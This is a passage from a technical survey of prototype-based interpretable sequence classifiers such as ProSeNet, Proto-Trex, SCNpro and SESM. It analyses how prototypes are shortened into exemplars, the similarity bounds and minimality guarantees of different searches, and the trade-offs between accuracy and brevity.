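Cutting only from the end can also leave irrelevant words at the beginning. In the toy example, deleting the last word, "slow", lowers the cosine similarity to the original to 0.78, so a threshold of 0.8 blocks the cut. Cutting further, to "the pizza is good", lowers it to 0.54. The sentence would therefore stay whole, although "good slow" has a similarity of 0.998 and a search that can delete words anywhere would find it easily.

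### What pruning did to the model

Accuracy on restaurant reviews was 93.64% both before and after pruning. This is weak evidence that the cut was a good one, because the model hardly needs this prototype. When Friedrich and colleagues removed it completely in the same set of experiments, accuracy fell only to 93.61%, a difference of at most about nine reviews in a test set of no more than 30,000. Removing just the prototype's last few words would therefore be unlikely to change accuracy noticeably.

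Explanations changed much more than accuracy did. For the input about "good food and kind service", the review that cheers for Oliver was the largest contributor before pruning, at 4.20. After pruning, it was no longer in the top four, where the smallest contribution was only 0.52. The largest contributor was now "Incredibly delicious!!!", one of the two prototypes that kept their full text. Its similarity to the input stayed at 0.84, but its weight rose from 3.04 to 5.02, which raised its contribution from 2.55 to 4.22.

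The similarities shifted slightly, which suggests write-back, and the weights of the final layer also changed, presumably because the program retrained that layer after pruning. As a result, the main explanation for the same input changed while the model's overall accuracy stayed the same. A user who asked only for shorter text might not expect this.

### What a similarity of 0.8 allows

A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If we scale the original and the shortened embedding to length 1, which doesn't affect cosine similarity, the distance between them is

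√(2 − 2 · 0.8) = √0.4 ≈ 0.632.

With write-back, this is also the most by which any input's similarity to the prototype can change. The similarity of an input e to a prototype p is the product e · p when both have length 1. Replacing p with p′ changes it by e · (p′ − p), which cannot exceed the length of p′ − p. The same calculation gives the limits for stricter thresholds:

| Minimum similarity τ | Angle | Largest possible change in an input's similarity |
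|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 36.9° | 0.632 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 0.447 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.316 |
| 0.98 | 11.5° | 0.200 |
| 0.995 | 5.7° | 0.100 |

The full change of 0.632 occurs only for particular inputs, such as one whose similarity falls from 0.316 to −0.316. The possible drop is smaller, but still large, for inputs that match the prototype well. In the published explanation, shortening the two prototypes changed their similarity to the input much less than the threshold of 0.8 allowed. One similarity rose from 0.90 to 0.92, when it could have fallen to 0.46. The other fell from 0.79 to 0.76, when it could have fallen to 0.26.

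Even a moderate change in similarity can matter if the prototype has a large weight. The Oliver review had a weight of 8.07 before pruning, so a similarity change of 0.632 could change its contribution by 5.1, more than the 4.20 it originally contributed.

These limits describe the geometry but are a poor guide to meaning. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for topic and one for sentiment. If the original is (3, 1) and the shortened text is (3, −1), the topic is the same but the sentiment is reversed. The cosine similarity is still (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so the shortened text just passes.

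*This Reads Like That* (2023) addresses this weakness by giving each dimension of the embedding its own weight in the similarity calculation. Pre-trained embeddings contain much more information than a classifier needs, and the weights can emphasize the dimensions that matter for the task, such as those that encode sentiment. In the invented example, a measure that ignored the topic would give the two vectors a similarity of −1, which would rule out the cut. A threshold of 0.8 would be easier to defend with such a measure, but only if the network had learned suitable weights.

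Unrelated texts can also have a similarity well above zero. Friedrich and colleagues found that any two clearly negative prototypes in their restaurant model had a similarity above 0.5, so two complaints about different things can score that high. A similarity of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that four fifths of the content survived.

Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the vectors. In the toy example, three two-word texts pass the threshold of 0.8: "good slow" at 0.998, and "good but" and "the but" at 0.894 each. "Good but" keeps the praise and loses the complaint. "The but" has no content, but its short vector points in roughly the right direction. Choosing the most similar of the shortest texts would avoid both here. SBERT is far more complex than this toy encoder, so the example shows only that the condition permits such results, not how often they occur.

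### A limit on changes in ProSeNet's activations

ProSeNet uses distances, so it needs a different calculation. Ming and colleagues don't give a limit on how much shortening can change a prediction. The derivation below is not theirs, but it uses only their activation formula, a = exp(−d²).

Suppose that write-back moves a prototype by a distance δ. An input's distance d from the prototype then changes by at most δ, by the triangle inequality. The effect on the activation depends on how steep the curve exp(−d²) is. Its slope has the size 2d · exp(−d²), which is largest at d = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, where it equals √(2/e) ≈ 0.858. Therefore

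|a′ − a| ≤ √(2/e) · δ ≈ 0.858 δ,

where a′ is the activation after the move.

If the prototype in the toy example moved to the embedding of "good slow", δ would be 0.224, and no input's activation could change by more than 0.19. For "good" alone, the limit would be 0.86, nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

The curve is steepest at an activation of 0.61. Inputs with activations near this value are the most sensitive to a change in the prototype, and they include many of the cases that readers see in explanations. In ProSeNet's explanation of the pizza review, the prototype "good food but worst service" has an activation of 0.69, where the slope is 0.84, almost the maximum.

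### From activations to predictions

A prediction changes only if another class overtakes the winning one. Let c be the winning class and c′ any other class, and let each prototype i move by δᵢ. The gap z(c) − z(c′) can shrink by at most 0.858 times the sum of |W(c, i) − W(c′, i)| · δᵢ over all prototypes. The prediction therefore stays the same if, for every other class c′,

z(c) − z(c′) > 0.858 · Σᵢ |W(c, i) − W(c′, i)| · δᵢ.

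The prototype "slow service greasy bland ever go back" has a weight of 4.64 for the negative class. If its weight for the positive class were zero and write-back moved only this prototype, by 0.1, the right-hand side would be 0.858 × 4.64 × 0.1 = 0.40. Every review whose class scores differ by more than 0.40 would keep its prediction. With two classes, a gap of 0.40 gives the winning class a probability of about 0.60, so only predictions that were already close to even could change.

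The pizza review has two negative prototypes, with weights of 2.1 and 1.1, which add 1.78 to the negative score. If nothing supports the positive class, no movement of these prototypes can change the prediction, because ProSeNet's weights and activations are never negative. Suppose instead that other prototypes add 1.00 to the positive score and stay where they are. The gap is then 0.78, and the condition becomes

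0.858 × (2.1 + 1.1) × δ < 0.78,

or δ < 0.28. In the worst case, both prototypes move directly away from the input, and the prediction changes at a δ of about 0.34. The general limit is thus somewhat cautious, but not by much.

The condition becomes far too strict when many prototypes move together. The restaurant model has 80 prototypes with appreciable weights, and the ten of these weights that Ming and colleagues print average about 2.2. If all 80 prototypes had this weight for one class and none for the other, and each moved by 0.1, the condition would require a gap of about 15, which hardly any review is likely to have.

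The limit treats every prototype as if it lay at the most sensitive distance from the input, but most lie much further away. At a distance of 2, for example, moving a prototype by 0.1 can change its activation by at most 0.009, about a tenth of what the general limit allows. A developer who has the model can use the actual distances. If a prototype at distance d moves by δ, its new activation must lie between exp(−(d + δ)²) and exp(−(d − δ)²). If δ is larger than d, the upper bound is 1. Adding up the worst cases for one input gives a much more useful condition, but the developer has to compute it separately for each input.

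The result also suggests how to choose ε in the threshold objective. If the prototype is at p after training and write-back replaces it with r(s), then δ = d(s), which the threshold keeps at or below ε. Suppose a developer wants to shorten one prototype without changing any prediction with a gap of at least 0.5. For a weight of 2.1, ε must be below 0.28, which would allow "good slow" in the toy example. For a weight of 4.64, ε must be below 0.126, and the shortest acceptable texts have four words. Prototypes with more influence on the prediction would therefore keep more of their text, whereas a single λ or ε for the whole model does not account for differences in influence.

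Shortening a prototype only for display cannot change predictions, so the limit then applies to the accuracy of the explanation. If the displayed text lies 0.224 from the prototype and the explanation shows the prototype's activation of 0.69, the activation of the text itself could be as low as 0.50.

All of these conditions assume that the encoder and the weights stay fixed, which is true in ProSeNet only after the last round of training. In Proto-Trex, the weight of the prototype "Incredibly delicious!!!" rose by two thirds while its text and similarity stayed the same, so a limit on how far prototypes can move would not have ruled out this change.

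## What "minimal" guarantees, and which searches achieve it

A threshold limits how far a shortened exemplar may lie from its prototype, but a search that respects the threshold may still leave in words it could have deleted. Whether the result is "minimal" depends on which of three meanings the word has. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* defines all three for inputs that crash a program, and the definitions also work for exemplars if "still crashes the program" becomes "still lies within the allowed distance". The table applies them to a 15-word exemplar cut from a 25-word review, where a text "qualifies" if it lies within that distance.

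| Claim | Meaning | Texts to encode to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | No shorter text cut from the same review qualifies | about 26.4 million |
| Irreducible | No smaller selection of the 15 remaining words qualifies | 32,766 |
| 1-minimal | Deleting any one of the 15 words breaks the condition | 15 |

The shortest possible exemplar is always irreducible, and an irreducible exemplar is always 1-minimal. The reverse is not always true in either case, and most searches achieve only 1-minimality.

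### Words that cancel each other

An invented four-word review shows how weak 1-minimality can be. The encoder again adds up word vectors, the prototype is (1, 0), and the allowed distance is 0.25.

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| not | (0, 0.8) |
| bad | (0, −0.8) |
| food | (0.5, 0) |
| lovely | (0.5, 0) |

The review "not bad, food lovely" adds up to (1, 0), which is the prototype. Deleting "food" or "lovely" moves it to (0.5, 0), which is 0.5 away. Deleting "not" or "bad" moves it to (1, −0.8) or (1, 0.8), which is 0.8 away. Deleting any one word breaks the condition, so the full review is 1-minimal. But "food lovely" also adds up to (1, 0), with half as many words.

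This happens because "not" and "bad" cancel each other, so deleting only one leaves the other's 0.8 with nothing to offset it. A program that tests one word at a time would therefore rate them as the two most important words in the review, even though deleting both doesn't change the match.

A beam search with w = 1 keeps only the nearest text at each length. It first deletes "food" or "lovely", which leaves a text at distance 0.5, because deleting "not" or "bad" would leave one at 0.8. It can then no longer reach "food lovely", and none of the shorter texts it visits qualifies, so it returns all four words. With w = 3, the beam keeps both texts at 0.5 and one of the texts at 0.8, either "bad food lovely" or "not food lovely". Deleting "bad" or "not" from that text gives "food lovely".

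A width of 3 doesn't always work. Suppose the review has three words of praise instead of two, each with the vector (1/3, 0). Deleting any one of them gives a distance of only 0.33, so these three deletions fill the beam and push out the useful ones. The search then returns all five words, and it would need w = 4 to find the three-word answer.

An irreducible text is not always the shortest one. For example, in the review "lovely food, superb, overpriced", let "superb" be at (0.9, 0) and "overpriced" at (−0.9, 0). The text "lovely food" is irreducible because neither word qualifies alone. But "superb" alone is 0.1 from the prototype, so it qualifies, and "lovely food" is twice as long as necessary.

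### What greedy, beam and exhaustive search deliver

Greedy deletion repeatedly removes the word whose deletion reduces closeness least, as long as the text still qualifies. It stops only when no remaining word can be deleted on its own without disqualifying the text, so its result is 1-minimal.

Beam search gives the same guarantee at any width if it runs to the end and returns the shortest qualifying text it found, choosing the nearest one in a tie. The nearest text of each length always stays in the beam, so the search tries all of its single deletions. A wider beam may find a shorter text, as it does in the four-word review, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

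For ProSeNet's printed score, which contains only distance, the same reasoning proves a weaker guarantee, that no single deletion would bring the result closer to the prototype. A deletion might still add almost nothing to the distance. In the pizza example, the search returned "the is good but slow", although deleting "the" or "is" would have added only 0.1.

Only exhaustive search guarantees the shortest text. It can try single words, then pairs, and so on, stopping at the first length at which a text qualifies, so it doesn't have to check all 33 million subsequences of a 25-word review. Such a review contains 68,405 texts of one to five words, about as many as there are reviews in ProSeNet's training set. A developer could therefore search exhaustively when a very short exemplar exists. If the shortest one has ten words, the search may have to encode 7.1 million texts. A protein of 275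 amino acids has about 12.6 billion subsequences of length five alone.

If adding words to a qualifying text never made it fail, a property called monotonicity, the quick single-deletion test for 1-minimality would also prove that an exemplar is irreducible. Suppose some smaller selection of its words qualified. Adding back all but one of the missing words would produce a text that still qualified, and the single-deletion test would have found it. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) uses monotonicity to skip tests whose outcomes follow from earlier ones.

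Distance to a prototype isn't monotone. "Food lovely" qualifies, but adding "bad" moves it 0.8 away. Even in software testing, a 1-minimal subset can be confused with the smallest one. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) correctly describes 1-minimality as a local optimum, but then states that it ensures "the smallest subset that maintains the desired property". The four-word review is a counterexample to the second claim.

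### Deleting several words at once

Delta debugging can delete cancelling words together because it removes whole blocks at a time. Zeller and Hildebrandt designed it in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002) to reduce a crashing input to the part that causes the crash. The algorithm splits the input in half and tests each half. If one half still causes the crash, it continues with that half. Otherwise it splits the input into smaller blocks, tests each block alone, and tests the input with each block removed. It keeps making the blocks smaller until they contain one element each, and stops when no single deletion preserves the crash.

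In Zeller's case study, printing an 896-line web page crashed the Mozilla browser. Delta debugging reduced the page to a single line in 57 tests. In the worst case it needs n² + 3n tests for n elements, or 700 for a 25-word review. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) describes delta debugging as widely used for reducing programs and test suites.

To use delta debugging on a prototype, a developer would replace the test "does it crash?" with "is it within the allowed distance?". On "not bad, food lovely", the second test would find the answer, since the second half of the review is "food lovely". If the customer had written "food not bad, lovely", each half would contain one of the cancelling words. Neither half would be within the allowed distance, nor would anything tested later, so the algorithm, which still guarantees only 1-minimality, would return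 all four words. The additive encoder gives both reviews the same embedding, so the difference comes entirely from word order.

Zeller's experiments also show how much the result depends on the test. When he shortened random input that crashed the program FLEX, 2,121 characters were left if any crash counted, and 6,749 if the program had to crash at the same place as before. The shorter input may have triggered a different fault. Similarly, a loose closeness condition can accept a short exemplar that lies near the prototype for a different reason than the full example did.

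*Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) applies delta debugging to neural networks, shrinking a model's input while keeping its prediction the same. None of these papers reports using delta debugging to shorten a prototype.

### Continuing past texts that fail

A search can also keep deleting words after the condition breaks, then look for the shortest text that qualifies. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach to find "sufficient input subsets", small groups of words that are each enough for the model to reach the same decision when all other words are masked. The program masks words one at a time, always choosing the word whose masking reduces the model's score least, until none are left. It then restores words in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold again.

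They continue past the threshold because the score can fall and then recover as more words are removed. Their definition requires each subset to be irreducible, but they prove only that the algorithm's subset is 1-minimal and is the smallest qualifying one on the path the algorithm followed.

The procedure continues past failing texts, but its weakness is that it follows only one sequence of deletions. On "not bad, food lovely", it would delete words in the same order as a beam search with w = 1, never test "food lovely", and restore all four words.

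Masking would change prototypes more than the search order would. Carter and colleagues replace a masked word with the average word vector, so the sentence keeps its length and the other words keep their positions. If ProSeNet did this, the reader would see "food lovely" while the encoder processed those two words plus two average vectors. Write-back would then store the embedding of an input that nobody can read. A developer could avoid this by deleting the words instead.

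*Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) later applied sufficient input subsets to models of program code. Neither paper applies them to prototypes.

### Fixing the length and swapping words

A search can also fix the number of words in advance and swap words instead of deleting them. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) test one such method, which they call Parallel Local Search, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. It starts from a random selection of words, tests an untested neighbouring selection, and moves there only if the score improves. Ten searches run in parallel from different starting points.

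In the four-word review, a local search over two-word texts succeeds from any starting pair. For example, "not bad" has a distance of 1, and swapping one of its words for "food" or "lovely" reduces the distance to 0.94. A second swap gives "food lovely", which has a distance of 0. The search considers only two-word texts, so it never has to pass through "bad food lovely".

Hase and colleagues looked for the words that best preserve a model's confidence in its original prediction, usually with a limit of 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. They compared several search methods on six text classification datasets. Only Parallel Local Search consistently did better than drawing random selections and keeping the best, by up to 7.6 points. One of the methods that did worse than random selection was a beam search with w = 3. That search used gradients to estimate which swaps would help,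 whereas ProSeNet runs the encoder on every candidate, so the result isn't direct evidence against ProSeNet's search. Still, it suggests that anyone who proposes a search for exemplars should compare it with random selection using the same amount of compute, which Ming and colleagues did not report doing.

To shorten a prototype, a developer would run the local search for one word, then two words, and so on, and keep the first text that qualifies. This could find shorter exemplars than deletion does, but it wouldn't guarantee even 1-minimality, because the search can miss a text that qualifies. A budget of 1,000 passes covers less than 2% of the 53,130 ways to select five words from a 25-word review. Checking afterwards whether any single word can still be deleted would take only a few more encoder runs. Hase and colleagues report no experiments on prototypes.

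### Minimal evidence for one prediction

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) introduced abductive latent explanations for image classifiers. Such an explanation is a list of facts about one input's embedding that guarantees the predicted class, meaning that any other input for which the same facts hold gets the same prediction. The paper applies a formal notion of minimality to this list, which shortens the evidence for a single prediction but leaves the prototypes unchanged.

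Their example is a network with five prototypes that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. An explanation limited to the most active prototype would show only the royal's beak, but that prototype's activation doesn't guarantee the prediction. Another image could have the same activation of 8 for that beak, but 6 and 7 for the emperor's beak and neck patch. Its scores would be 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network would predict an emperor.

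A longer list can close this gap. If an explanation lists the highest activations in order, every activation it leaves out must lie between 0 and the lowest one listed. With the royal's beak at 8 and the emperor's neck patch at 3, all the others are at most 3. In the worst case for the prediction, the emperor's beak and the black back are both at 3 and the royal's crest is at 0. The emperor then scores 81 and the royal 95, so the two listed activations guarantee the prediction. The neck patch is evidence for the losing class, but it belongs in the explanation because its activation limits how strong the remaining evidence for that class can be.

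The general proof works the same way. The class scores are weighted sums of the activations, so the worst case sets each activation to one end of its possible range. A program calculates that case for each rival class and checks whether the predicted class still has the highest score. This takes only arithmetic. Formal explanations in terms of pixels usually require a solver, a program that searches for a counterexample and can take far too long on a large network.

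Soria and colleagues also build explanations from distances between patches of the image and prototypes. If a patch lies close to one prototype, the triangle inequality limits how close it can be to any other. Their program adds such distances until they guarantee the prediction, then tries to remove each one. Removing distances one at a time is enough to make the list irreducible, because the problem is monotone. Leaving out a distance can only widen the possible ranges, so a distance needed in a longer list is also needed in any shorter list cut from it. However, the program estimates the ranges conservatively, so a smaller list might guarantee the prediction without the program being able to prove it.

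The explanations turned out to be long. This table gives the average number of activations they had to list:

| Images | All predictions | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
| Cars (Stanford Cars) | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Pets (Oxford Pet) | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds (CUB200) | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers (Oxford Flowers) | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |

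The ten most active prototypes therefore usually did not guarantee the prediction. With patch distances, correct predictions about birds needed 671 facts on average. Incorrect ones needed 98,000, which is every possible pair of a patch and a prototype.

Soria and colleagues acknowledge that people can't use explanations this large, but regard the size as a finding about prototype networks rather than a fault of their method. They also note that the prototypes don't correspond directly to human concepts, and that one of their methods exceeded a two-day limit on some of the high-resolution datasets.

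*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to networks that use cosine similarity, softmax scores or Gaussian distributions. On bird images, explanations needed an average of 314 activations for the original type of prototype network and 18 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net has no negative weights, and most of its weights are zero, so few prototypes can affect any one class. On the same images, the methods based on distances or angles ran out of time for the cosine and Gaussian networks.

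Both papers test only image classifiers. ProSeNet also has no negative weights, and its activations never exceed 1, so similar reasoning would apply to its text models, but the guarantee would probably still need a long list of facts. In the explanation of the pizza review, two prototypes add 1.78 to the negative score. A single positive prototype with a weight of 2.2, about the average of the weights that Ming and colleagues print, could outweigh them if nothing else limited its activation. Even with a list of two facts, the reader might have to read two training reviews of 25 words each, which someone would still have to shorten.

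### Several minimal exemplars for one prototype

Even a provably shortest exemplar may not be unique. In the pizza sentence, "good slow", "good but" and "the but" all pass the cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, and no single word does, so all three pairs satisfy the strictest definition of minimality.

A reader who sees only one of the shortened versions can't know that the others exist. "Good but" and "the but" are each fairly similar to the original, yet their similarity to each other is only 0.6. A reader who sees "good but" may conclude that the prototype stands for qualified praise, although a text without any praise would match it equally well.

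Similar ties occur in practice. The web page that crashed Mozilla contained several tags of the kind that caused the crash, and delta debugging returned only one. Zeller suggests running it again on the rest of the page to look for other causes. Carter and colleagues build this into their method, masking each sufficient subset they find and searching the remaining words for another. In one beer review they found three separate groups of words, each enough on its own for the model to predict a good aroma rating.

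Repeating the search in this way would show readers of a prototype more than one exemplar, but it wouldn't find every tie. It never returns two exemplars that share a word, so it can't list both "good slow" and "good but". It can also miss an exemplar that shares no words with the ones it has found. After it removes "good" and "slow" from the pizza sentence, "the pizza is but" remains. The similarity of those four words is 0.71, which is below the threshold, so the search stops, even though "the but" alone would qualify.

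For short texts, a developer can count the ties. The pizza sentence has 15 pairs of words to check, and a 25-word review has 300. An explanation could then show the nearest exemplar and the one that differs most from it, or at least state how many others are equally short.

Ties matter more with write-back, because choosing between "good but" and "good slow" then changes the network's activations as well as what the reader believes about the prototype. The tie-breaking rule, such as taking whichever text the search found first, becomes part of the classifier.

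## Models that learn short prototypes directly

Beam search and delta debugging shorten long training examples by removing parts of them. Several models avoid this step because they are trained from the start to compare short pieces of text, so their prototypes already stand for phrases or sentences. The models differ in how they choose the pieces and in whether the network uses only the short text displayed.

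### Fixed-length segments in SCNpro

Ni, Chen and colleagues (2021) replaced ProSeNet's recurrent encoder with a convolutional one in *Interpreting Convolutional Sequence Model by Learning Local Prototypes with Adaptation Regularization*. A convolutional filter of width w covers w neighbouring elements and slides along the sequence one element at a time, so a sequence of T elements has T − w + 1 segments of that length. Their model, SCNpro, has 50 filters of each width, so it represents each segment as a vector of 50 numbers.

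Each prototype pⱼ keeps only its best match among the segment vectors z(t):

sⱼ = the largest value of exp(−‖pⱼ − z(t)‖²) over all positions t

This is ProSeNet's activation formula applied to a segment instead of a whole sequence. As in ProSeNet, the final layer multiplies the activations by non-negative weights and sums the results for each class.

For reviews, the filters are three, four and five words wide, counting punctuation marks as words. A 25-word review has 23 + 22 + 21 = 66 segments of these lengths, compared with more than 33 million subsequences, so the network can check every segment. Each width has its own prototypes, because vectors from filters of different widths aren't comparable.

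In one printed explanation, a customer complains about a drinks shop but calls the girl at the register nice. SCNpro classifies the review as negative on the basis of these matches:

| Segment in the review | Prototype | Activation | Negative weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is terrible . | absolutely terrible . | 0.99 | 1.53 | 1.51 |
| very disappointed . | is the worst | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
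| was nice but the | good. but the | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Unlike ProSeNet, SCNpro also shows which part of the input matched. In the last row, the network has learned that praise followed by "but" usually precedes a complaint.

### How SCNpro's prototypes become real segments

Ni and colleagues give every class the same number of prototypes and add three terms to the training loss. The first pulls each training sequence's best segment towards a prototype of the right class, the second pulls each prototype towards a real segment from its own class, and the third keeps prototypes apart. After training, a single projection sets each prototype to the vector of the nearest segment from its class.

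When Ni and colleagues removed the pull towards real segments, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 73.3% on one set of heartbeat recordings and from 97.1% to 76.0% on proteins. They attribute the drop to the projection, which has to move prototypes much further if training hasn't kept them near any segment.

After projection, the network compares inputs with exactly the segment that is displayed. A convolutional filter's output depends only on the text inside its window, so "was awesome !" produces the same vector wherever it occurs.

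The same property causes errors that a longer prototype could avoid. "Was awesome !" is one of SCNpro's strongest positive prototypes for restaurants, with a weight of 1.54. The invented review "nobody at our table thought it was awesome !" is a complaint, but it contains that segment, so the activation is exactly 1. Other segments may add to the negative score, but words outside the three-word window cannot lower this activation.

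Fixed widths also cut phrases in awkward places. The strongest positive prototypes for Amazon products include "case . but i knew", which few readers could interpret. Other prototypes are nearly identical, such as "very pleased with" and "i am very pleased with". Ni and colleagues acknowledge some duplicates. A likely cause is that they calculate the penalty for similar prototypes separately for each filter width, so it doesn't penalize a three-word prototype for resembling a five-word one.

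Unbroken segments suit heart recordings better than deletion because they preserve the timing. SCNpro's filters for these recordings cover 30 and 50 measurements, or 0.24 and 0.40 seconds. For proteins, its widest filter covers 30 amino acids. One prototype of that length has its largest weight for the MnmG protein family, and the seven neighbours the paper shows from the test data all belong to that family.

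### The criticism of ProSeNet's search

Ni and colleagues argue that ProSeNet's search can't reliably produce short prototypes. ProSeNet learns prototypes that match the embeddings of whole sequences, so a search for the nearest subsequence tends to keep most of the text and remove only marginal words. They also object that the user can't set the prototypes' length and that the search is too slow for long series.

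A published comparison of ProSeNet and SCNpro uses a review that praises a restaurant's service and food. ProSeNet's three closest prototypes each contain 26 to 28 words and punctuation marks, taken from reviews that contain 30 to 50. One mentions tacos and handmade tortillas, and another describes children collecting tickets in an arcade. SCNpro's matches for the same review are "was awesome !", "are delicious ." and "service was great". On two sets of heart recordings, ProSeNet's shortened prototypes kept an average of 78.4% and 87.4% of the original signal.

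ProSeNet's own results partly contradict this criticism, because the search cut proteins by half, which is more than a marginal reduction. But the shortened reviews were still, on average, three times as long as SCNpro's widest text filter. The objection about control is correct for the printed score.

The results on heart recordings are harder to judge because Ming and colleagues didn't shorten their ECG prototypes, so they have no figures to compare. Ni and colleagues also don't say which of the two published stopping rules they used, and the result may depend on that choice. The search finished on both datasets, which Ni and colleagues attribute to the modest length of the series, so these results don't show that it is too slow in practice.

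### What brevity costs in accuracy

Ni and colleagues tested SCNpro and ProSeNet on the same data as two networks without prototypes, a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (LSTM). The table shows average accuracy in percent over ten runs.

| Task | SCNpro | ProSeNet | Difference | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, two classes | 95.17 | 96.36 | −1.19 | 95.69 | 96.36 |
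| Amazon reviews, two classes | 92.05 | 94.01 | −1.96 | 92.75 | 94.18 |
| Yelp reviews, five classes | 70.04 | 68.94 | +1.10 | 70.37 | 70.40 |
| Amazon reviews, five classes | 67.34 | 67.41 | −0.07 | 68.11 | 69.95 |
| Heartbeats (MIT-BIH) | 97.41 | 95.94 | +1.47 | 97.50 | 97.55 |
| Heart attacks (PTB) | 96.43 | 94.51 | +1.92 | 96.94 | 95.26 |
| Proteins (UniProtKB) | 97.09 | 95.96 | +1.13 | 97.91 | 96.37 |

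SCNpro does worse than ProSeNet at telling positive reviews from negative ones. On Yelp, it makes about 2,450 more errors in a test set of some 206,000 reviews. It does better on four of the other five tasks and about equally well on the five-class Amazon task, so short prototypes don't consistently reduce accuracy.

The two models also have different encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prototype length. The plain CNN, which uses the same filter widths as SCNpro, falls 0.67 and 1.43 points behind the LSTM on the two-class tasks. More than half of SCNpro's deficit is therefore present without prototypes. Some of that may still come from using short spans, since a filter five words wide can't connect the beginning of a review with its end.

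Adding prototypes to the CNN lowers its score by 0.1 to 0.8 points on all seven tasks. Adding them to the LSTM, as ProSeNet does, doesn't lower the score on two-class Yelp reviews but lowers it by 2.5 points on five-class Amazon reviews. SCNpro's lead over ProSeNet on five-class Yelp reviews therefore comes from ProSeNet scoring below the LSTM. SCNpro doesn't beat the ordinary CNN or LSTM on that task.

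These results suggest that a developer can use prototypes of three to five words and lose at most about two points on tasks like these, but they don't isolate the effect of length. A cleaner test would vary only the filter width.

### Word-level prototypes in Proto-Trex

Proto-Trex has a sentence-level version, whose prototypes users can prune, and a word-level version. *Interactively Generating Explanations for Transformer-based Language Models* (Schramowski, Friedrich and colleagues, 2021) describes how the word-level version selects words. The transformer produces one embedding per word, and each prototype represents k words. Comparing every selection of k words would be thorough but slow, since a 25-word review has 12,650 selections of four words.

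One remedy is a sliding window, as in SCNpro. The window selects k words, each d words after the previous one, where d is called the dilation. A text of l words has l − d(k − 1) window positions. A 25-word review therefore has 22 positions for a four-word window with no gaps (d = 1) and 19 for one that takes every second word (d = 2). Dilation lets a prototype connect words that are further apart, but the gaps must all be equal. In "The food was delicious and the service awesome", a four-word window with d = 2 can select "food delicious the awesome" but not "food delicious service awesome".

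The other remedy adds an attention layer that scores each word and passes on only the highest-scoring ones. For prototypes of four words, it keeps eight words and compares all 70 ways of choosing four of them, which allows irregular gaps between the chosen words. The layer leaves the words' embeddings unchanged.

The embeddings make these short prototypes less transparent than SCNpro's. A transformer computes the embedding of "good" from the whole sentence, so the vector for "good" in "good food" differs from the one in "not good at all". Schramowski and colleagues note that even a window of neighbouring words carries some information about the rest of the text, and that this information is hard to display. The vectors the network compares may therefore depend on many more words than the reader sees.

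Projection would not solve this problem, and Schramowski and colleagues ruled it out for word-level prototypes because it can move them to positions that are bad for classification. The displayed words are therefore only neighbours of the prototype, and their embeddings also depend on words that the reader doesn't see.

### Selected subsequences in SESM

*Learning to Select Prototypical Parts for Interpretable Sequential Data Modeling* (Zhang, Gao and Ma, 2022) presents SESM, a model that learns which elements of the input to keep. SESM has several selectors, called heads. Each head marks every element with a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop), so it can combine words from different parts of a sentence. An encoder then turns each head's selection into a separate vector, c_h for head h. The model multiplies each vector by a non-negative weight p_h, adds up the results, and classifies the sum.

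To explain a head in SESM, a program searches the training data for the selections that activate it most and shows them as examples. These examples illustrate what the head tends to select, but SESM doesn't use them when it makes a prediction. It has no stored prototype vectors and doesn't measure similarity to past cases.

Three penalties shape the selections during training:

| Penalty | What it discourages | Formula |
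|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Two heads selecting the same elements | Σ max(0, 2 − ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²) over pairs of heads |
| Stability | One head producing dissimilar vectors for different inputs | Σ (1 − cosine similarity) over pairs of inputs, for each head |
| Locality | Heads selecting too much | Σ (selected elements / N) over heads |

Here sᵢ is the list of ones and zeros from head i, and N is the length of the input. The locality penalty is like the length penalty λ · |s|, except that it is applied during training and measures length as a share of the input. Zhang and colleagues introduced it after some heads selected the entire sequence and others selected nothing.

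The locality penalty alone wouldn't prevent one head from selecting everything while the other seven select nothing. The penalty would be 1, the same as if eight heads each selected a different eighth. The diversity penalty helps because the seven empty selections are identical, and each of their 21 pairs adds 2 to it.

The diversity penalty is weak for non-empty selections. With ones and zeros, ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² is the number of elements on which two heads differ, so the penalty is zero once they differ on two. In the pizza sentence, one head could select "the pizza is good" and another "pizza is good but" without penalty, although the two selections share three of their four words.

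Encoding the selections separately keeps discarded elements from affecting the vectors c_h, but they can still affect the prediction, because another network reads the whole input to calculate the weights p_h, which set how much each selection counts. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the benefit when they say that separate encoding completely eliminates the effect of the discarded elements. The stability penalty could make this problem worse. If a head's vectors pointed in nearly the same direction for every input, the model would have to distinguish inputs mostly through the weights.

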